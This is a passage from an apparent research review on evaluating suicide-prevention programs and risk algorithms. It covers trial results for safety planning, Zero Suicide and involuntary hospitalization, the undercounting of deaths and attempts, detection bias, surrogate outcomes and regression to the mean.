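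The safety plan group had 42% fewer suicide events (attempts, preparations for an attempt, and related hospital stays) than the comparison group, with 1.82 events per person per year versus 3.11 (rate ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.78). It also had 55% fewer attempts (rate ratio 0.45, 0.31 to 0.65). Of this group, 98% completed the session in jail and 86% took at least one call, but only 27% took four or more. Weinstock and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same method in emergency departments, where suicidal behavior was about 45% lower over six months than with usual care.

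The safety plan group made fewer suicide attempts than the comparison group, but a similar share of each group made at least one. About 45% of the safety plan group and 47% of the comparison group had no suicide event during the year. The difference came from people with many events: 27 people in the comparison group had 10 or more, compared with 12 in the safety plan group. The time to a person's first event hardly differed (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.73 to 1.20). The outreach trial counted only each person's first self-harm, so it could have missed the kind of benefit Weinstock and colleagues found.

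The trial was too small to determine whether the method reduced deaths by suicide. Three people died by suicide, and officials could not determine the manner of another 10 deaths. The researchers also did not learn why the method worked. The two groups did not differ significantly in outpatient treatment visits, problem-solving or sense of belonging, and together these accounted for only about 10% of the effect.

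### Caring contacts

Caring contacts are brief messages from a care team that ask nothing of the patient. *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and appropriateness of treatment engagement strategies* cites studies in which these messages reduced suicidal thoughts and attempts when sent after discharge from a hospital or another acute care setting. The messages in the outreach trial also opened with an expression of concern, but they then invited the patient into a program and repeated the invitation.

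The evidence may not apply to everyone an algorithm flags. People leaving acute care know why someone is writing to them, and their risk is high. *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and appropriateness of treatment engagement strategies* describes a pilot of caring contacts in primary care, which sent messages to 59 patients and surveyed 14 of them on whether the approach was acceptable and practical. The pilot was not designed to measure suicide attempts.

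*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed three studies of messages sent to strangers who seemed at risk from what they wrote or answered online. In one, about 70% of the replies were positive, and some users described feeling hope, but the percentage leaves out people who did not reply. In another, personalized messages with a link to a crisis line did not significantly increase its use compared with a standard message. Replies and helpline use do not measure suicide attempts or deaths.

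### Changing care across a whole system

Zero Suicide, a model for health care organizations, sets a routine for all patients, whereas the programs described so far add to the care of selected ones. Clinics screen every patient and assess those who screen positive. They write a safety plan with patients at risk, advise them on making their homes safer, and then provide treatment aimed at suicidal thoughts and behavior. An early version began in 2001 at Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where suicide deaths among behavioral health patients later fell by nearly 80%.

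*Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates* (Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues, 2025) studied outpatient mental health care at six large US health systems from 2012 to 2019. Four of them adopted the Zero Suicide model during those years. For each of the four, the researchers used an interrupted time series, fitting a trend to the monthly rate of suicide attempts, including deaths, before the start date and testing whether the trend changed afterward.

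| System and start date | Monthly trend before | Change in trend | Monthly trend after (our calculation) | Suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, December 2017 | +0.44 | −0.69 (p = 0.04) | −0.25 | No significant change |
| B, April 2019 | −0.11 | −0.65 (p = 0.05) | −0.76 | Fell |
| C, April 2017 | +0.04 | −0.13 (p = 0.003) | −0.09 | Fell |
| D, October 2016 | −0.24 | +0.23 (p = 0.35) | −0.01 | No significant change |

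Ahmedani and colleagues conclude that the model reduced attempts in three of the four systems, and they describe the fourth, system D, as keeping a lower, stable rate. That overstates the change in system D, where the median rate was 35.0 attempts per 100,000 patients before the model started and 34.3 after. In system B, attempts were already falling before the model started, and there were only about nine months of data afterward.

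An interrupted time series assumes that the old trend would have continued, so anything else that changed around the start date could produce the same pattern. Ahmedani and colleagues had hoped to use a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same time, but the systems' rates had not been moving in parallel beforehand. US hospitals also switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, which probably raised the number of attempts recorded. The researchers think this made their estimates conservative, but it could also have exaggerated the benefit. A jump in recorded attempts partway through the earlier period would make the trend before the start look steeper and the later slowdown look like an improvement.

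The study shows more clearly how much care an organization can deliver through its own clinicians. In 2019, the four systems screened patients at 73% of visits. They assessed 77% of people who screened positive and gave a safety plan or advice on home safety to 82% of those whose assessment confirmed a risk. In the outreach trial, fewer than 40% of patients had any contact with either program.

#### Suicide care in primary care

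Many people at risk never see a mental health specialist. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (Richards, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a similar routine, covering 333,593 patients at 19 primary care sites in Washington State. The clinics started the program at randomly ordered dates until all had it (a stepped-wedge design). Patients answered a short yearly screening. Those with frequent suicidal thoughts completed a fuller risk assessment, and those who reported a plan or intent met a social worker the same day to write a safety plan. Staff had reminders in the electronic record, regular performance reports and help from trained facilitators.

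Attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit fell from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients, a 25% reduction (difference 1.5, 95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.6). Random start dates make this stronger evidence than the Zero Suicide time series. Gregory Simon, who led the outreach trial, is a co-author of both studies.

The additional safety plans probably do not explain the whole reduction in attempts. Per 10,000 patients, clinics wrote 5.5 more plans and recorded 1.5 fewer attempts. If the additional plans were the only cause, we calculate that at least 27% of the people who received them would otherwise have attempted suicide within 90 days, far above the risk in most groups that screening finds. At the low end of the interval, 0.4 fewer attempts, that share would be about 7%.

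Other parts of the program may have helped. The social workers also offered short-term counseling, and the clinics introduced screening and care for alcohol and drug use at the same time because the trial was originally designed to test alcohol care. Richards and colleagues could not separate the effects. New courses of psychotherapy fell slightly, from 216 to 208 per 10,000, so an increase in therapy does not explain the result. Chance may also have made the estimated effect too large. The study had 80% statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size) only for a difference of at least about 2.2 per 10,000, and significant results from studies with limited power tend to overestimate the effect.

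### Matching the intensity of care to risk

In *Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth*, Asarnow, Clarke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a health system that already uses Zero Suicide can get better results by giving more care to people at higher risk. The 301 participants were aged 12 to 24 and had recent suicidal behavior, active suicidal thoughts, or a history of attempts or repeated self-injury along with depression. Half received the health system's improved routine care. The other half also received care that varied with the risk level an algorithm assigned them. Those at lower risk had monitoring, care management and digital tools, while those at higher risk could also have DBT skills groups and individual therapy, according to *Tailored treatment approach shows promise for reducing suicide and self-harm risk*, a press release from UCLA Health,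 part of the university where Asarnow works.

After 12 months, 8.09% of the stepped-care group and 9.59% of the comparison group had attempted suicide, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Total self-harm, which includes self-injury without intent to die, was 54% lower with stepped care (relative risk 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.79). For about every 10 young people who received the program, one fewer harmed themselves. Depression also improved more with stepped care, and nobody in either group died.

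The trial was designed to test the effect on suicide attempts, but by our calculation only about 26 participants made one, too few to detect a moderate effect. The result for self-harm is encouraging, but it was a secondary outcome in one small trial, and *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents*, an earlier meta-analysis, pooled 30 results on self-harm and found no effect overall (0.99, 0.80 to 1.21). UCLA Health points out that attempts were less common than expected in both groups and takes this as support for Zero Suicide, but the trial cannot show what Zero Suicide contributed because both groups had it.

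### Involuntary hospitalization

Doctors can respond by hospitalizing a person against their will. Every US state allows this if mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, and it happens an estimated 1.2 million times a year. Comparing people who were hospitalized with people who were not would give a misleading estimate of hospitalization's effect, because doctors hospitalize those who seem to be in the most danger.

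In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied the effects of involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone arrives at an emergency department there for an involuntary evaluation, the next available physician takes the case, so which physician a person sees is close to random. Physicians near the low end of the range hospitalize 64% of the people they evaluate, and those near the high end hospitalize 93%, according to the researchers' summary on a New York Federal Reserve blog (*A Danger to Self and Others*, Liberty Street Economics, 2025).

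Suppose two such physicians each evaluate 10,000 people, and the second hospitalizes 2,900 more than the first. If 29 more of the second physician's patients die by suicide or drug overdose within three months, and nothing else differs between the two groups, the additional hospitalizations caused the additional deaths. On average, each additional hospitalization raised the patient's risk of dying from these causes by 1 percentage point (29 ÷ 2,900). We chose the 29 deaths to match the study's result, which came from a statistical model covering all the physicians.

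Hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, raising it by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.3%. These estimates apply only to the people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release with a referral to outpatient care, about 43% of those evaluated. The study does not estimate the effect of releasing people whom every physician would hospitalize.

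The most likely explanation is that hospitalization disrupted people's lives. More than half of the people evaluated had held a job in the previous year. Among people whose cases were judgment calls, hospitalization lowered earnings and led more of them to use homeless shelters for the first time. It did not noticeably increase their use of outpatient care or how regularly they took medication.

The result is from one county, and Emanuel and colleagues expect effects to vary between places. The outcome combines suicides with overdoses, so the increase in suicide alone is unknown. The estimate would be biased if physicians who hospitalize more people also differ in other ways that affect their patients, such as how they talk to the people they send home. There were too few cases to tell whether hospitalization had a different effect on people with a high predicted risk, who are the people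 an algorithm would flag.

Research on hospital stays, voluntary or not, suggests a benefit for some people. *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (2024) analyzed 196,610 visits by veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, 71.5% of which led to a hospital stay. Among veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day, those who were hospitalized had a lower risk of another attempt over the next 12 months, according to the review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*. Hospitalization made no difference for most of those with suicidal thoughts only or an attempt two to seven days earlier. The study did not randomly assign patients, so it would underestimate the benefit if doctors admitted the people at greatest risk for reasons missing from the records.

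In the first three months after discharge from hospital, the suicide rate is about 100 times the global average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Beyond risk*. Critics of hospitalization often cite this high rate, but it does not show that hospitals cause harm, since the people admitted were already at very high risk. *Beyond risk* also attributes the rate to the sudden loss of structure after discharge and delays in starting outpatient care, which better follow-up could address.

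### Police checks and hidden thoughts

A wellness check can end in an involuntary evaluation. In Allegheny County, police officers made 22.5% of the referrals that Emanuel and colleagues studied. Family members and friends, who made about half, must persuade a county official that an evaluation is justified, but officers can bring a person in on their own authority. Police also take people to the hospital when someone else made the referral.

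The study offers only indirect evidence on these checks. A reader of the Liberty Street Economics article pointed out that hospitalization had no significant effect among people referred by police. The researchers replied that there were too few such cases to conclude that the effect was zero. Everyone in the study had also reached an emergency department, so the study cannot show the effects of the check itself, such as saving someone in immediate danger or frightening someone who is not. It therefore cannot estimate how checks requested by platforms or schools affect suicide.

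Fear of such responses can also make suicide risk harder to detect. Richards and colleagues note that some patients do not report suicidal thoughts because they fear an overreaction and a loss of autonomy. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. This may be partly because they were more severely ill, but distrust could also keep people from seeking help the next time.

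Algorithms can flag a person who would deny suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, which is one argument for using them. Richards and colleagues suggest studying them for this purpose. But the advantage ends when the clinician who receives the flag has to ask the patient about suicidal thoughts. If patients learn that a flag can lead to a locked ward, they have more reason to say that nothing is wrong. Hospitals also have an incentive to overreact. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes institutions that use risk assessments mainly to protect themselves from liability, and so admit people who may not benefit.

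### Why the highest-risk people may not benefit most

A risk model ranks people by how likely they are to attempt suicide. A clinic with limited staff would prefer to rank them by how much its care would reduce that likelihood, and the two rankings can differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an attempt within a year | 10% | 4% |
| Attempts without the program | 100 | 40 |
| Reduction in risk from the program | 10% | 50% |
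| Attempts prevented | 10 | 20 |

A risk model would correctly rank Group A above Group B, and flagging Group A would give a PPV of 10%, compared with 4% for Group B. Yet the clinic would prevent twice as many attempts by treating Group B. This could happen if the people in Group A had already had every treatment the clinic offers and those in Group B had never had any.

If the program instead reduced risk by 25% in both groups, it would prevent 25 attempts in Group A and 10 in Group B, so ranking by risk would be right. With these numbers, Group B should come first only if the percentage reduction in risk is more than 2.5 times as large there as in Group A. Ranking by risk is therefore a reasonable default when nobody knows who responds to the care, but it works poorly when the response varies widely.

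The effect of an intervention can depend on who receives it and when. In the jail trial, the benefit was concentrated among the people at highest risk, who had many suicide events. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* describes a trial by Bennewith and colleagues of a general practice program for people who had harmed themselves. The program had no significant effect overall. Among patients who had also harmed themselves before that episode, the odds of repeating were lower with the program (odds ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.98). Among those with no earlier history, the odds were higher (1.32, 1.02 to 1.70), so sending the program to everyone would have harmed some lower-risk patients. The veterans' hospitalization study found a benefit only in the first day after an attempt.

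In Simon and Shortreed's preliminary analysis of the outreach trial, care management seemed to work somewhat better for patients with a predicted risk above 1% than for those below 0.5%. The ratio between the two hazard ratios was 0.66, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.16, so the difference could be due to chance. For skills training the ratio was 0.93, which suggests that it did about as badly for patients at high predicted risk as for the rest. Even after a trial of nearly 19,000 people, it is still unclear whether a risk score identifies the patients who benefit.

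#### Predicting benefit instead of risk

In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler and colleagues (2020) distinguish risk models from models that produce an individualized treatment rule. To build such a rule, researchers need data on similar patients who received different treatments. A model estimates each patient's risk under each treatment, and the rule recommends the treatment with the lower estimated risk. Because nobody receives both treatments at once, the accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the patients who received one treatment match those who received the other. Randomization makes a good match much more likely.

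Kessler and colleagues suggest using the risk score as one input to a model for choosing treatment, or offering treatment only to people above a certain risk and then choosing among them by expected benefit. They planned to use a trial of intensive case management after psychiatric discharge to develop a treatment rule for the 60% of patients with a meaningfully raised risk.

Interian, Kimbrel and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention*, call on researchers to make this kind of matching of patients to treatments the field's next goal. Treatments recommended for high-risk patients often cut later attempts by about half on average, but some patients benefit greatly and others not at all. The veterans' hospitalization study estimated that admitting patients according to its rule would reduce attempts by 16%. A second rule, for choosing between psychotherapy and antidepressants,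 had an estimated benefit of 7.7% across attempts, suicide deaths, psychiatric admissions and emergency visits.

Researchers calculated these percentages from past records by estimating what would have happened if doctors had followed a rule. Interian and colleagues say that prospective trials will have to test them. Most existing suicide prevention trials are too small to produce a stable rule, and researchers have rarely checked such rules on patients from other places. Interian and colleagues propose developing rules from the records of large health systems, which have enough patients, and then testing each rule in a smaller randomized trial. They suggest starting with safety planning and caring contacts, which these systems already use widely.

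## How deaths and attempts are counted

Testing a treatment rule, like every evaluation described so far, depends on records of who attempted suicide and who died. These records arrive late and miss many events, and a program can change what staff record without changing what happens to patients.

### From a death to a data point

A coroner or medical examiner investigates a possible suicide and may examine the scene, order an autopsy and wait for toxicology results before certifying the cause of death. A state or local vital records office registers the certificate and sends it to the National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). There, software or a trained coder turns the written cause into a standard code. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* counts a VA patient's death as a suicide if its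 code is U03, X60 to X84 or Y87.0.

The record then enters the National Death Index, which researchers can search for a fee to find out whether people in their studies have died. A more expensive search also gives the cause of death. The VA and the Department of Defense search the index together every year, and VA researchers link the results to patients' medical records.

Suicides take longer than most deaths to appear in national data because they are investigated. *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) compared weekly copies of the national database with the final file for 2023. The table shows the share of death records available at each point.

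| Time since death | All causes | Suicide | Drug overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 85.3% | 33.4% | 3.0% |
| 8 weeks | 97.3% | 77.6% | 26.1% |
| 16 weeks | 99.4% | 92.7% | 70.0% |
| Time to reach 95% | 7 weeks | 19 weeks | 33 weeks |

Because some death records arrive late, an evaluator who compares recent deaths with final figures from a year earlier can find a decline that never happened. Eight weeks after the deaths, the suicide count would be about 22% too low. Late records probably also explain why KFF's count of US suicides in 2025 is nearly 300 higher than the provisional count from May 2026.

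According to CDC's *National Death Index*, the final index file for a calendar year comes out at least 12 months after the year ends. A preliminary file can come out within weeks, but it will lack most suicides from late December.

The VA then needs more time to work out which of the people who died were veterans. Its September 2019 report, for example, covered deaths through 2017 (*Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*). The delay has not shortened since. The 2026 report came out at the end of September with figures for 2024 (Kime, 2026, *Veteran suicides declined in 2024 for second straight year*), so a death in January 2024 took about 32 months to appear in the published figures.

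The VA introduced a new version of its risk algorithm in June 2025, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, McCarthy's slides from the VA's Office of Suicide Prevention. If the VA keeps to the same schedule, its annual report will not cover the new version's first full year until autumn 2028. VA researchers can analyze the linked records sooner, but they still have to wait for the index.

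### Suicides missing from the count

A death counts as a suicide only if the investigator concludes that the person meant to die. When the evidence is unclear, the investigator may record the death as undetermined or accidental. Drug overdoses are especially hard to classify. *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note* analyzed about 32,000 US suicides and found that the odds of a recorded suicide note were 70% higher for drug poisonings than for deaths in which intent is more obvious. This is probably because investigators often need a note before calling an overdose a suicide, so many overdose suicides without a note may be missing from the count.

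Uncertainty about which deaths were suicides can obscure a trial's results. In the jail trial of safety plans, deaths of undetermined manner outnumbered suicides by more than three to one. Counting suicides and overdoses together, as Emanuel and colleagues did, avoids this problem but includes accidental overdoses, which suicide care may do little to prevent.

Health systems that rely on their own staff to report suicides can miss most of them. VA staff who learn of a patient's suicide or suicide attempt report it to a national tracking system, the Suicide Prevention Applications Network (SPAN). *Ascertainment of Patient Suicides by Veterans Affairs Facilities* (2021) checked these reports against the National Death Index for 11,148 veterans who died by suicide from 2013 to 2017 and had used VA care in the year of their death or the year before. VA sites had reported 3,667 of the deaths (32.9%).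 An unpublished VA review of 2011 deaths found a similar share, 35.8%, ranging by region from 23.5% to 61.5%.

Sites were more likely to report the suicides of veterans who were younger, had clinical risk factors or had visited recently, and less likely to report suicides by poisoning. Site reports could therefore make a good program look harmful. Suppose 100 people die by suicide in a program group and 100 in a comparison group of the same size. The program brings patients in more often, so staff hear about 45 of the deaths in its group and 33 in the comparison group. An evaluator using site reports would conclude that the program raised suicides by 36%.

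Searching the index for everyone in both groups avoids this, because the investigators who certify deaths rarely know who was in a program. The search requires each person's identifying details, which hospitals have but social media companies usually lack.

### How attempts enter the record

Unlike deaths, suicide attempts are not recorded on certificates. An attempt usually enters a hospital's data only if the person seeks care, a clinician records that the injury was intentional, and a coder then assigns a self-harm code. Many attempts never lead to a hospital visit.

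Studies of diagnosis codes often report a PPV, which here is the share of coded events that really took place. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, cite earlier research that found a PPV of 0.85 for suicide attempts and 0.96 for suicidal thoughts. So about 15 of every 100 coded attempts were something else. The PPV does not measure how many real attempts have no code. To find those, researchers have to check the records of people without a code.

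#### Finding self-harm that has no code

*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a search for self-harm that was never coded in the records of 1.33 million veterans from 1999 to 2019. The researchers used positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the uncoded group as a mixture of veterans who had harmed themselves and veterans who had not, and estimates how many resemble the coded cases. An ordinary classifier would treat everyone in that group as not having harmed themselves, and would learn to repeat the coders' omissions. The algorithm used ages, diagnoses, procedures and other structured data, but not the text of clinicians' notes.

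Of the veterans, 1.85% had a self-harm code, but the algorithm estimated that 10.46% had harmed themselves. Reviewers checked the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one for each percentage point of estimated probability from 1% to 97%. By our calculation, about 48 of the charts should have described self-harm if the probabilities were right, but the reviewers found 39. The researchers adjusted for the difference and lowered their estimate to 7.91%. By that estimate, 23.4% of the veterans with self-harm documented anywhere in their records had a self-harm code (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

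The share of suicide attempts that receive a code could be higher or lower than the study's figure, because the study also covered self-harm without intent to die. VA clinicians record suicidal behavior in standard note templates as well as in codes, which may be one reason they use the codes less. Under coding rules, coders often record an injury as accidental when the note does not make the patient's intent clear.

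Software that analyzes clinical notes can find some suicide-related emergencies that diagnosis codes miss. Psychiatric News' *Why Are Youth Who Visit EDs for Self-Harm Difficult to Detect?* describes a 2023 study in which researchers manually reviewed the records of children's emergency visits and found that diagnosis codes alone missed 29% of the children with suicide-related emergencies. Edgcomb and colleagues (2026) identified such emergencies more accurately by combining the text of notes with structured data than by using only codes and the main complaint.

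#### Two lists of the same attempts

The VA tracks suicide attempts through diagnosis codes in its medical records and staff reports in SPAN. Hoffmire, Stephens and colleagues (2016), in *VA Suicide Prevention Applications Network*, compared the two sources for October 2010 to September 2014.

| Where the attempt appeared | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SPAN only | 21,559 | 42.7% |
| Medical record only | 17,158 | 34.0% |
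| Both | 11,801 | 23.3% |
| Total | 50,518 | 100% |

The small overlap suggests that many attempts are on neither list. SPAN included 33,360 people, among them 40.8% of the people who had an attempt diagnosis. If it also included 40.8% of everyone else who attempted suicide, we calculate that the true total is about 82,000 people, about 31,000 of whom are on neither list. This estimate is rough. The true total is higher if serious attempts tend to reach both lists, and lower if the lists differ mainly because they define an attempt differently. For example, SPAN counts attempts that caused no injury, and the diagnosis codes do not.

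The lists can also show opposite trends in attempts. From fiscal year 2013 to 2014, the number of people with an attempt diagnosis fell by 33%, from 10,316 to 6,927, while the number with an attempt in SPAN rose by about 4%, by our calculation. A program that began at the start of fiscal 2014 would have seemed to reduce attempts sharply or increase them slightly, depending on which list was used.

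Researchers can also ask people directly about suicide attempts, through surveys or interviews, instead of relying on records. This picks up attempts that were not treated in a hospital, but it misses people who have died or dropped out of the study, and some participants will not want to disclose an attempt.

### Detection bias

Detection bias arises when a program changes the chance that staff notice and record an event. Suppose a clinic's patients make 1,000 suicide attempts a year and the clinic records half of them. A new program prevents a fifth of the attempts but also trains staff to ask about suicide more often, so they record 70% of the rest. Recorded attempts rise from 500 to 560, even though actual attempts fall from 1,000 to 800.

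| | Before the program | After the program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attempts | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Share recorded | 50% | 70% | +40% |
| Recorded attempts | 500 | 560 | +12% |

A program that prevents suicide attempts can appear to cause them if it also increases the share that are recorded. Suppose that 1,000 attempts would occur without the program and 50% would be recorded, for a count of 500. If the program prevents 200 attempts but raises the share recorded to 70%, the count changes by a factor of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, to 560, and the program appears to have caused 60 attempts. If the share recorded rose only to 62.5%, the count would stay at 500 and the program would appear to have no effect.

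The error can also make a program look more effective than it is. If true attempts stay at 1,000 but the share recorded falls from 50% to 40%, the clinic will report a 20% reduction that did not happen. This could happen if patients learn that admitting to an attempt may lead to involuntary hospitalization and stop telling staff.

Suicide risk programs change how often staff ask patients about suicide. In the neurology clinics where Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues tested pop-up alerts, clinicians documented a suicide risk assessment at 22% of visits with an alert, compared with 8% of visits by similar patients a year earlier. As of March 2026, a record 88% of VA patients had completed a yearly suicide risk screening, according to the American Legion's *VA boosts veteran suicide risk screening, evaluations to record levels* (2026). These figures don't measure how many more attempts staff recorded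 as a result, but they make it risky to compare attempt counts from before and after a program starts.

A comparison group solves the problem only if staff record attempts equally well in both groups. If both clinics in the example recorded 50% of attempts, the counts would be 500 and 400, and the evaluator would correctly find a 20% reduction even though half the attempts went unrecorded. If only the program's clinic recorded 70%, the comparison would be as misleading as the one in the table. Randomly assigning patients does not prevent this difference in recording, because it arises after the program starts.

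Evaluators can reduce the bias by counting events that would probably be recorded anyway, such as deaths and attempts that lead to a hospital stay. They can also count injuries whose intent is unclear, so that changes in how clinicians label injuries don't affect the total. The outreach trial did both. Using software to read clinical notes is a less certain remedy, because a program that leads clinicians to write more about suicide gives the software more to find.

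### When another measure can stand in for death

Because suicide deaths are rare and slow to reach the records, most evaluations rely on a surrogate outcome, which is measured in place of deaths. A surrogate is a valid substitute only if people who score worse on it are more likely to die by suicide and the program's whole effect on deaths passes through it. In that case, knowing whether a patient was in the program adds nothing to an estimate of their risk of death once an evaluator knows their result on the surrogate.

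Checking this condition requires studies that measure both the surrogate and deaths and are large enough to detect an effect on deaths. Such studies are uncommon, which is partly why researchers need the surrogate.

#### Suicidal thoughts

People who report suicidal thoughts are more likely to die by suicide. But McCarthy's slides show that 72% of VA patients who died by suicide had reported no suicidal thoughts on the standard depression questionnaire. Some may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have developed them later. If a program halved the risk of suicide for everyone who reported suicidal thoughts and did nothing for the rest, it would prevent only about 14% of the suicides.

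A program can also affect deaths without changing suicidal thoughts. Advice on making the home safer might save someone who goes on thinking about suicide for years, but it would seem useless if a study measured only those thoughts. Conversely, hospitalization can ease a patient's suicidal thoughts for a few weeks but cause them to lose the job or home that helped keep them alive.

#### Engagement with care

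Appointment attendance is an even less direct measure of suicide attempts and deaths. In the jail trial, safety plans reduced suicide events without significantly changing outpatient visits, so measuring only visits would have missed the benefit. Visits can also rise without a detectable change in deaths, as they did among patients flagged by the VA's algorithm.

#### Nonfatal attempts

Nonfatal attempts seem the best substitute for deaths because the two are so closely related, but whether an attempt is fatal depends on such things as the method and how soon help arrives. A program that reduces attempts by 20% will reduce deaths by 20% only if it prevents the same share of the attempts that would have been fatal, as Ross and colleagues assumed.

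### People who survive and people who die

People who survive suicide attempts only partly overlap with people who die by suicide. In *Mortality following non-fatal suicide attempts by Veterans in Veterans Health Administration care*, Hein, Cooper and McCarthy followed 8,243 veterans with a nonfatal attempt in their 2005 records. By the end of 2017, 1.6% had died by suicide, 4.6% from other external causes such as accidents, and 30.7% from any cause. Adjusted for age and gender, their suicide rate was 4.5 times that of other VA patients (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.4).

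A recorded attempt is therefore a strong warning sign, but few of the veterans who died by suicide had one recorded in 2005. The study also followed about 4.6 million veterans with no recorded attempt that year. If their risk was lower by the same factor of 4.5, we calculate that about 16,000 of them died by suicide, compared with about 130 of those with a recorded attempt. The group with a recorded attempt would then include fewer than one in 100 of the suicides. That share would be higher if the study had counted attempts from other years and attempts with no code.

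The share of attempts that are fatal also varies between groups. Among US adults who are not veterans, men die by suicide at about four times the rate of women (28.7 versus 7.2 per 100,000), although women attempt suicide at least as often. Adolescents were about three times as likely as adults to report an attempt in 2025, but they are less likely to die by suicide. A program that works mainly for teenage girls could therefore prevent many attempts but few deaths.

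In the 2018 data that Harris and colleagues analyzed, deaths made up 8% of all suicide attempts and deaths among VA patients, but only 1% among the patients whom the VA's algorithm flagged.

Many trials combine attempts and deaths into a single outcome to gain statistical power, so the result mostly reflects nonfatal attempts. Suppose a comparison group has 92 nonfatal attempts and eight deaths, the same proportions as among VA patients, and a program group of the same size has 67 nonfatal attempts and eight deaths. The combined outcome is 25% lower in the program group, although the same number of people died. Reporting deaths separately would show this, but with eight deaths in each group, the trial could not rule out a substantial increase or decrease in deaths.

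## Finding out what would have happened without the program

Even complete records of suicide attempts and deaths would show what happened to the people an algorithm flagged, but not what would have happened to them without the program. To judge whether the program helped, evaluators have to estimate this counterfactual from other people or other times, and the easiest estimates are often badly wrong.

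### People flagged at their worst

Algorithms flag people when their risk is unusually high, often because of a recent crisis, and many crises pass. Suppose a clinic's patients have a 5% chance of attempting suicide in any three months when they are in crisis and a 1% chance when they are not. At the end of March, the algorithm flags 1,000 patients who have been in crisis since January. About 50 of them attempted suicide during those three months. By April, half of the 1,000 are no longer in crisis, without any help from the program. From April to June we would expect 30 attempts, 25 among the 500 patients still in crisis and five among the other 500.

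If the clinic starts a program that has no effect, attempts among the flagged patients will still fall from 50 to 30, and a before-and-after comparison will show a 40% reduction. If the program prevents 10 of those 30 attempts, the count will fall from 50 to 20, and the clinic would credit the program with preventing 30 attempts, three times the true number.

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme measurement tend to be closer to average when measured again. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested a well-known program in Camden, New Jersey, that used daily hospital data to find patients with repeated admissions. Nurses, social workers and health coaches visited the patients at home and went with them to appointments. The patients' chance of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after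 they enrolled than in the six months before.

The trial randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care, and the usual-care group improved just as much. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program group and 61.7% of the usual-care group were readmitted to hospital. The before-and-after result also depended on the baseline. When Finkelstein and colleagues measured the change from a six-month period that began 18 months before the program, the chance of an admission seemed to have risen by 29 points.

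Veterans with high suicide risk scores show the same pattern. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) applied the REACH VET algorithm to records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. Among patients the algorithm would have flagged, the share with a recorded suicide attempt was 7 percentage points lower in the next six months than in the previous six. Among patients flagged after the program began, it was 10 points lower. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 10 points to the program.

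Evaluators cannot compare deaths before and after the flag in the same people, because everyone was alive on the day of the flag. They can compare people flagged this year with people flagged in an earlier year, but they have to assume that nothing else changed between the two years.

### Why rescues are not lives saved

The number of wellness checks that a social media company or school has requested is a process measure, not a count of lives saved. To estimate lives saved, an evaluator would need to know how many of the people flagged would have died without a check, how many of those deaths the check prevented rather than delayed, and how many deaths the response caused.

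Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company requests 1,000 checks and responders find everyone alive. Without the checks, 100 of these people would have attempted suicide that day and 10 would have died. The checks save eight of the 10, but three of the eight die by suicide later in the year. The checks also lead to 300 involuntary hospital stays. If each stay raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose by 1 percentage point, as Emanuel and colleagues estimated for judgment-call cases in Allegheny County, about three more people would die. The checks would then have saved about two lives overall. With other plausible numbers, the same 1,000 checks could save 50 lives or cause a net loss, so the number of checks doesn't show how many lives the program saved.

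### Why accuracy can fall when care works

The 1,000 flagged patients at the invented clinic would make 30 suicide attempts in three months without the program, so the model's PPV is 3%. Suppose another 70 patients, whom the model did not flag, attempt suicide. The table shows what an evaluator would measure after clinicians started acting on the flags, depending on the effect of their care.

| Effect of the care | Attempts among the 1,000 flagged | Measured PPV | Measured sensitivity |
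|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3% | 30% |
| Prevents 10 attempts | 20 | 2% | 22% |
| Prevents all 30 attempts | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Causes 10 more attempts | 40 | 4% | 36% |

The model ranks patients equally well in all four rows, but its PPV falls when care helps patients and rises when care harms them. The online skills training in the outreach trial seems to have increased self-harm, so if a clinic had sent its flagged patients to that training, the PPV would probably have risen.

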